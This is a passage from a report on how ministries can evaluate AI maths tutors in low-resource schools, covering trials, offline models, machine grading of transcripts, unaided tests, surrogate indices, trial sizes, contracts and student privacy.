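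A trial registered in *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) comes closer to ordinary use. It runs in 28 UK schools from September 2026 to June 2027, with about 15,000 students. The AI tutor opens a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins when a student asks for one. The main outcomes are STAR Maths scores for all students and for those from low-income families.

Independent trials in England will follow in 2027, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies to investigate how AI affects how…*. One will test Gemini's Guided Learning for mathematics homework over six weeks. Another will compare biology lessons with and without AI and test students again about three weeks later. Eedi also plans pilots in Guyana, India and sub-Saharan Africa, some through WhatsApp.

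### Which methods work offline

The tutors trained by Dinucu-Jianu and Scarlatos can run without an internet connection because both teams started from small models that anyone can download. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At the usual two bytes each, they take up about 14 gigabytes of memory. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces this to about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on many laptops, though compression can make the model less accurate.

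Training needs much more powerful computers than tutoring does, but a developer has to do it only once for many schools. Scarlatos and colleagues used GPT-4o to write and score training examples, but their finished tutor runs without it. Both teams released their code, so a developer could repeat the training with a newer model. But they trained on mathematics in English, so a ministry would have to check how well a small model writes Hausa or Twi before relying on its hints.

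LearnLM runs on Google's servers, so schools need an internet connection to use it. Another developer could apply the same method to an open model but would have to pay for expert ratings. The Taipei planner could probably run on an ordinary computer, since it mostly compares a limited number of problem sequences. However, it gets its evidence about each student from a language model that reads chats and code, so an offline version would need a small model that can do this reliably. It would also need a bank of problems at several levels of difficulty. The Taipei team generated theirs with GPT-4o and had teaching assistants check the problems before the course began.

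## Evaluating a tutor where few teachers can watch it

In Eedi's UK trials, qualified teachers checked every message the AI tutor drafted. Few low-resource schools can spare a teacher for this, and a student who uses a tutor on a family phone may have no adult watching. A ministry has to judge such a tutor from samples of its conversations, usage records and occasional tests.

### What researchers have measured so far

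Two Stanford University reviews show how rarely researchers have tested lasting learning. In March 2026, Fesler and colleagues identified 20 studies of AI in education with strong causal evidence. Students generally did better while they had the AI, but results were mixed once they worked without it. Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) updated the review in November. They started with 868 newly collected papers, found 201 randomised trials or similar studies, and accepted 32, bringing the total to 52.

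Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence still does not show whether AI tools can produce long-term gains. The lasting gains they cite come from tests given only three days to a week after the teaching. In one of those studies, by Heldreth and others, 58 US high-school students learned neuroscience from either an interactive AI tool or a digital textbook. In another study, by Gardella and others, 22 university programmers worked with an AI assistant or a human partner, then took a test alone about a week later. The assistant improved their work at the time but not their performance on the later test.

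The reviews contain little about low-resource settings. The reviewers mainly search one preprint archive, so they can miss reports by development organisations, and the March review left out the World Bank's trial in Benin City. The November additions include the Gemini trial in Sierra Leone, but most of the new studies took place in universities.

### Four stages of testing

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) divides evaluation into four stages and recommends a minimum test for each. Thirty experts agreed on it, building on earlier work by the philanthropic Agency Fund.

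| Stage | Minimum test | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Experts review replies to 30 to 50 typical messages | The tutor usually replies as intended | Whether students will use it |
| Product | Developers count students who try the tutor and who return | Students can and do use it | Whether use helps them |
| User | Researchers combine a record of behaviour, a short survey and a check outside the app | Students work or think differently | Whether they learn more |
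| Impact | Evaluators compare students with and without the tutor | This version raised learning in these schools | Whether other versions or schools would do as well |

For the model stage, developers collect typical student messages and set a pass mark for the replies. In its slides on the playbook, the Agency Fund (2025) recommends including messages with spelling mistakes, mixed languages and attempts to trick the tutor. It also advises experts to write the ideal answers themselves, because correcting a language model's draft is harder than writing an answer.

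Fifty messages are too few to reveal uncommon failures. A tutor that fails on 6 percent of messages has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 50. In Port Loko, each pair of students sent roughly 130 messages in eight weeks, so at that rate a pair would receive about eight bad replies.

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with known answers, lets a ministry compare models before choosing one. Fab AI, Google's partner in the Sierra Leone trial, publishes rankings of models on pedagogy and on visual reasoning, which many mathematics problems require because they depend on a diagram (*Quality Assurance in AI including Benchmarking of Gender Bias*). Fab AI's wider framework also covers how a product reaches users, what they experience and whether outcomes improve. The UK government (2026) is in the early stages of developing a national benchmark for AI tutors.

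A model can do well on such a test and still teach badly. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-4o was good at diagnosing errors in Telugu but often gave answers away in conversation. A ministry should therefore test whole conversations, with the prompts, translation software and textbook material that students will use.

For the product stage, the playbook advises developers to test changes and measure whether more students start using the product and come back. A developer who followed only this advice could end up with a tutor that gives answers sooner. In its next stage, the playbook warns that students can use tutoring apps heavily "without true learning", and it recommends measuring at least one early sign of harm. For a tutor, this could be the share of problems on which a student asks for help before attempting a solution.

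For the impact stage, the Agency Fund recommends testing what users can do without the AI. It also advises measuring what help the comparison group already has, because those students may be using a free chatbot. If so, the trial compares the tutor with the chatbot, and a tutor that teaches nothing could look good if the chatbot harms learning. Evaluators also have to record which version of the model each student used, since developers often change it during a trial.

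The Agency Fund notes that impact evaluations often cost millions of dollars and advises waiting until a product is mature before running one. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* similarly advises funders not to demand such evaluations too early. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* instead proposes measuring impact once the product works, then using quick experiments to improve it, and measuring impact again when enough has changed.

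IDinsight's order seems safer for tutors. Checks of use and satisfaction would probably have missed the harm from the plain chatbot in Turkey. A small early trial in which students take the final test without AI could at least show whether better results on the cheaper measures come with more learning. The trial need not cost millions if the ministry already has a suitable test.

### Grading conversations by machine

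A tutor with thousands of students produces more conversations than teachers can read, so developers often use a language model to grade them. They start with a rubric, a list of qualities a good conversation should have. The Agency Fund recommends about five qualities, because longer lists cost more to apply and some qualities, such as brevity and completeness, conflict.

Next, they turn each quality into a question answerable from the transcript. "Did the tutor state the final answer before the student's first attempt?" is easier to answer consistently than "Did the tutor encourage thinking?", which leaves too much to opinion. Acharya and colleagues did this in Nepal, dividing teaching quality into seven yes-or-no checks. The grading model reads the rubric and a transcript, and answers each question.

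To find out whether its answers are reliable, teachers grade a random sample of the same transcripts without seeing the machine's verdicts. Suppose they check 200 conversations for leaked answers, with these invented results:

| | Teachers found a leak | Teachers found no leak |
|---|---|---|
| Machine flagged a leak | 12 | 12 |
| Machine flagged nothing | 8 | 168 |

The machine and the teachers agree on 180 of 200 conversations, or 90 percent. That sounds good, but a program that never flagged anything would also agree with the teachers 90 percent of the time. A better measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

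kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Teachers find leaks in 10 percent of conversations and the machine flags 12 percent. If their judgments were unrelated, they would still agree 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88 = 80.4 percent of the time. Kappa adjusts for this, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The program that never flags anything scores 0, while the machine, which agrees with teachers 90 percent of the time, scores (0.90 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804), or 0.49.

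Two teachers should also grade the same transcripts separately. If they often disagree, the question is probably unclear, and a machine cannot be expected to match both. At three minutes per transcript, 200 transcripts would take each teacher ten hours.

The sample also allows the ministry to correct the machine's figures. In the example, the machine catches 60 percent of leaks and wrongly flags 6.7 percent of the other conversations. The corrected leak rate is:

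leak rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of leaks caught − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.12 − 0.067) ÷ (0.60 − 0.067), or 10 percent, which matches the teachers' count. Suppose these results are for English, and that in Hausa the machine catches only 30 percent of leaks, with the same false-alarm rate. If it again flags 12 percent of conversations, the true leak rate is 23 percent. A ministry that looked only at the flags would think the leak rate was the same in both languages.

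A tutor may make more mistakes in some languages than in others, because models generally do worse in languages with less training text. If the same model tutors and grades, it may also miss its own mistakes. A ministry therefore needs teachers to grade a separate sample for each language, although these teachers may be hardest to find for the languages in which the model does worst.

Even perfect grading measures only how the tutor behaves. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others with 199 US college students. During practice, some students immediately received the correct answer and an explanation, while others first got encouragement and hints. The first group scored higher on the test afterwards. A rubric that penalised the tutor whenever it gave an answer early would have favoured the less effective tutor, so developers should check their rubrics against what students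 learn.

### Cheap tests without the tutor

A ministry can test students' unaided ability without paying for a large trial. The simplest way is to give a short paper test on unannounced days. Staff pick a few schools at random each month, collect the devices and give each student ten questions. With four different sets of questions, a class covers 40 questions, and each student spends at most about 20 minutes. Some questions should come from earlier grades, for students who are far behind.

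Telephone tests avoid travel and can reach students during holidays or school closures. Interviewers can ask children to explain their answers, as they did in the five-country tutoring trial. But calls work better for short arithmetic questions than for geometry, and the results exclude families without a phone.

A developer can also turn off hints and chat for a few questions in each session, such as the first five, which could cover last month's topics. This costs almost nothing and covers every active student. However, students at home can open another chatbot, and the program testing them is the one that taught them. The results are more reliable when sessions are supervised and some questions have an unfamiliar format. A ministry can compare a sample of the results with a paper test.

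If a class finishes fractions in March, a paper test in June can include four fraction questions as a delayed test. Staff should try to find and test students who have left or are absent, because the remaining students may be stronger than the original class.

Students also learn from ordinary lessons, so rising scores alone do not show that the tutor helped. A ministry that cannot supply every school at once can use a lottery to decide which schools get the tutor first. The schools still waiting then provide a comparison at little extra cost. The Agency Fund recommends planning a staged rollout like this early, since it is hard to create a comparison group once everyone has the tutor.

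### Signs of dependence in the logs

Between tests, usage records can help a ministry decide which students or schools to check first. Each warning sign in the table below could have a harmless explanation.

| Sign in the logs | Harmless explanation | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| A student finishes much faster than classmates without AI | The student already knows the topic | Lock help for five similar questions |
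| Practice scores rise but unaided scores do not | The unaided questions are harder | Use matching questions for both |
| The first message repeats the question or asks for the answer | The student does not know how to begin | Check whether the student attempts the next problem |
| A student needs as much help on the tenth problem as on the first | The problems have become harder | Repeat an early problem without help |
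| Time falls only on questions that are easy to paste into a chatbot | Those questions have become easier | Test both types under supervision |

Walker and colleagues cite a study by Rismanchian and others that used the last sign. Like Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, the study compared written problems with graph problems. On supervised tests after ChatGPT's release, students also did worse on written problems relative to graph problems, which suggests that they had skipped some of the practice they needed.

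Heavy use and long messages are easy to misread. The Agency Fund suggests that longer sessions and more frequent visits indicate motivation, and that longer, more complex messages reflect growing mastery. But a student who depends on the tutor may also return often, and a message may be long because the student pasted in the homework question. Developers should remove copied text before they analyse a student's language.

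To find out whether a tutor is doing harm, a ministry has to compare its users' unaided scores with those of similar students who do not have the tutor. A large gap between practice and unaided scores does not show harm by itself. In Turkey, the gap was 33 points for students whose tutor had guardrails and 15 points for those with the plain chatbot, but the plain chatbot was the one that reduced exam scores.

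### Predicting later results from early ones

A ministry may want to know how a tutor will affect school-leaving exam scores several years away. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict such effects from early results. The method needs the trial's records of who had the tutor and each student's early results. It also needs older records from other students that show the same kinds of early results and their later exam scores.

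Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) explain the method in three steps in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*:

1. Researchers use the older records to work out how early results predict the later outcome.
2. They apply this relationship to every student in the trial.
3. They compare the average prediction for students with the programme and students without it.

Athey and colleagues define the surrogate index as:

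index = E[Y | S, X, older records]

Here Y is the later outcome, S is the set of early results, and X is what researchers knew about the student beforehand, such as previous marks. E is the average of Y among students in the older records with the same S and X. If the relationship is linear, researchers can estimate the long-term effect by multiplying the programme's effect on each early result by that result's weight in the prediction, then adding up the products.

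The method depends on three assumptions. First, students must have received the tutor at random or by an equivalent process. Second, the early results must capture every way the tutor affects the later outcome, so that two otherwise similar students with the same early results have the same prospects whether or not they used the tutor. Athey and colleagues call this surrogacy. Third, early results must predict the later outcome in the trial as they did in the older records, which they call comparability.

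AI can break the last two assumptions by changing what a homework mark means. Suppose that in records from before chatbots, an extra SD in homework marks predicts 0.3 SD on a later exam, and an extra SD on a short unaided test predicts 0.5 SD. A new tutor raises homework marks by 0.6 SD but lowers unaided scores by 0.1 SD. The index predicts:

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = +0.13 SD

If the tutor did the extra homework, the higher marks reflect no extra skill. Without the homework term, the prediction is −0.05 SD, so including homework makes a predicted loss look like a gain. Surrogacy then fails because a student who used the tutor knows less than a student with the same marks who did not. Comparability also fails if comparison students now use chatbots, because their marks no longer reflect the same skill as marks in the older records. This is a realistic risk, since Strömberg and colleagues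 found that AI users' homework marks rose while their exam scores fell.

Athey and colleagues show that researchers cannot check whether the assumptions hold from these two sets of records alone. They recommend combining several early measures. Their example is a clickbait advertisement that attracts clicks but no purchases. Someone who counted only clicks would overrate it, and also measuring the time visitors spent on the website would help correct the mistake. For a tutor, adding measures helps only if some of them come from tests students take without AI, because minutes of use, messages sent and homework marks may all rise for the same reason.

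The index has worked fairly well for other programmes. Athey and colleagues used data from the first six quarters after a Californian job-training programme to estimate its effect on employment over nine years, and came close to the measured result. Bernard and colleagues tested the method on nine long trials in developing countries, mostly of cash, health and similar programmes. It underestimated positive effects by 0.05 SD on average, partly because the early measures missed some of the benefits. With a tutor, the early measures may instead miss a harm, such as lost practice, which would make the index overestimate the tutor's effect.

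Technology companies face a similar problem, because they run short experiments but care about results months later. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. Exceptions are more common when a platform changes the quality of its content. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but was higher than the comparison group's after three months.

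These experiments mostly compare early use with later use, so they do not show that use predicts learning. But the experts' practical advice also applies to schools. They found that elaborate indices seldom predict an outcome much better than an early measurement of that outcome. For a tutor, this means using a short unaided test this term to predict unaided scores next year. The Center for Global Development suggests building an index from measures of use and user behaviour, but an index for a tutor would be risky unless it also included such a test. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, which is also needed to find out whether an index works.

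### How many schools a trial needs

Before starting a trial, researchers calculate the smallest effect it could reliably detect. If the trial assigns the tutor by school rather than by student, this minimum depends mainly on the number of schools.

The plans for Rori's follow-up pilot in Ghana, in the AEA RCT Registry, provide realistic numbers. They put the share of variation in scores that lies between schools at 0.09. With 24 schools, half of them using the tutor, and about 105 students in each, the smallest detectable effect is:

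2.8 × √(0.09 ÷ (0.25 × 24) + 0.91 ÷ (0.25 × 24 × 105)) = 0.36 SD

The 2.8 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of finding a true effect of this size at the usual 5 percent significance level. The 0.25 is one half times one half, because half the schools are in each group. The first term under the root is the uncertainty from differences between schools (0.015), and the second is from differences between students (0.0014). Differences between schools account for more than 90 percent of the total. With so few schools, a more exact calculation replaces 2.8 with about 2.9 and gives 0.38 SD.

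The next table uses the simpler formula to compare other designs.

| Schools | Students tested in each | Total students | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 105 | 2,520 | 0.36 SD |
| 24 | 210 | 5,040 | 0.35 SD |
| 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 0.29 SD |
| 48 | 105 | 5,040 | 0.25 SD |

Doubling the number of students in the same 24 schools hardly reduces the smallest effect the trial can detect. A trial that tests 25 students in each of 48 schools can detect a smaller effect than the original design with fewer than half as many students, but it may cost more if schools are far apart or each one needs its own devices.

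Scores from before the programme also help, because they account for some of the differences between schools and students. If they explain half of the variation at both levels, the 24-school trial can detect an effect of about 0.25 SD. An effect of 0.1 SD would be worthwhile for a cheap tutor, but even with these scores, a trial would need about 155 schools to detect it.

A delayed test needs even more schools. If a gain of 0.36 SD fades to 65 percent in a year, as Mindspark's results suggest it might, only 0.23 SD remains. Without earlier scores, a trial would need about 57 schools to detect that. A trial just large enough for the final test will often be too small to show whether the gain lasted.

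### Who acts on a bad result

The Center for Global Development's policy brief assigns each stage of evaluation to a profession. Engineers evaluate the model, for example, and economists evaluate impact. The brief also recommends that developers set a pass mark before release. But it does not set a similar mark for withdrawing a tutor already in schools, or say who should make that decision. Before the first lesson, when nobody has a disappointing result to defend, a ministry should set that mark and choose who will decide.

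If the ministry waited for statistical proof of harm before stopping the tutor, it would often act too late. Suppose the tutor lowers unaided scores by 0.2 SD, about as much as the plain chatbot did in Turkey. Without earlier scores, the 24-school trial would show a statistically significant loss only about one time in three. A stricter rule, stopping the tutor whenever its schools were at least 0.1 SD behind, would stop a harmless tutor about one time in five.

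A sensible compromise is to make the first response small and reversible. After one bad result, the ministry could limit the tutor to supervised lessons, switch off features that give answers, and test more schools within weeks. If the second test also gave bad results, it would end the programme. A safety problem, such as dangerous advice to a child, would justify stopping immediately.

Funders can make this easier by paying for the tests at the start and keeping that money separate from the developer's budget. The Agency Fund recommends using an independent evaluator, registering the design in advance and publishing negative results. Few AI products for education currently report such evidence, according to a World Bank blog post by staff of Fab AI, the Gates Foundation and the Bank. If a funder asks only how many students a tutor has reached, the developer has little reason to look for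 harm.

Contracts can tie part of a developer's payment to unaided scores, but chance strongly affects such payments. In the 24-school example, a tutor that teaches nothing would appear to raise scores by at least 0.1 SD about one time in five, so a contract that paid a large bonus at 0.1 SD would often reward luck. Payments that rise gradually with the estimated gain, averaged over several terms, would reduce this problem. A fixed fee for keeping the service running would also protect small companies that could not survive one bad result.

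The contract should count every enrolled student in the results, including those who never log in. Otherwise a developer could improve its results by neglecting weak students. An outside body should choose the test questions and the schools, and the developer should not know either in advance. That body should also try hard to test absent students, because schools may be tempted to keep weak students at home.

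A ministry has less control over free tools. It can remove a free tutor from the timetable or close school accounts, but it cannot take a chatbot off a family's phone. If general chatbots are harming learning, the ministry's options are to change homework and exams and to advise students and parents.

Evaluation also creates risks for children, because conversations with a tutor can include family problems, health worries or a parent's phone number. The Center for Global Development calls for privacy safeguards when evaluators study users' behaviour, and the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* recommends that governments set clear expectations on privacy, safety, bias testing and age-appropriateness. Evaluators can remove names and numbers before anyone grades a transcript, store the key that links students to test scores separately, and delete the text after a fixed period. If a grading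 model runs on a foreign company's servers, the contract should state whether the company may keep the transcripts or train on them.

Parents need an explanation in a language they understand, and some will need it read aloud. Children should be able to refuse too. Using the tutor and sharing data for research should be separate choices, so that a child who declines the research keeps the lessons. Evaluators should report how many families refuse, because those families may differ from the rest. A paper test with a random code instead of a name reveals far less about a child than months of conversations with the tutor, and it measures learning more directly.
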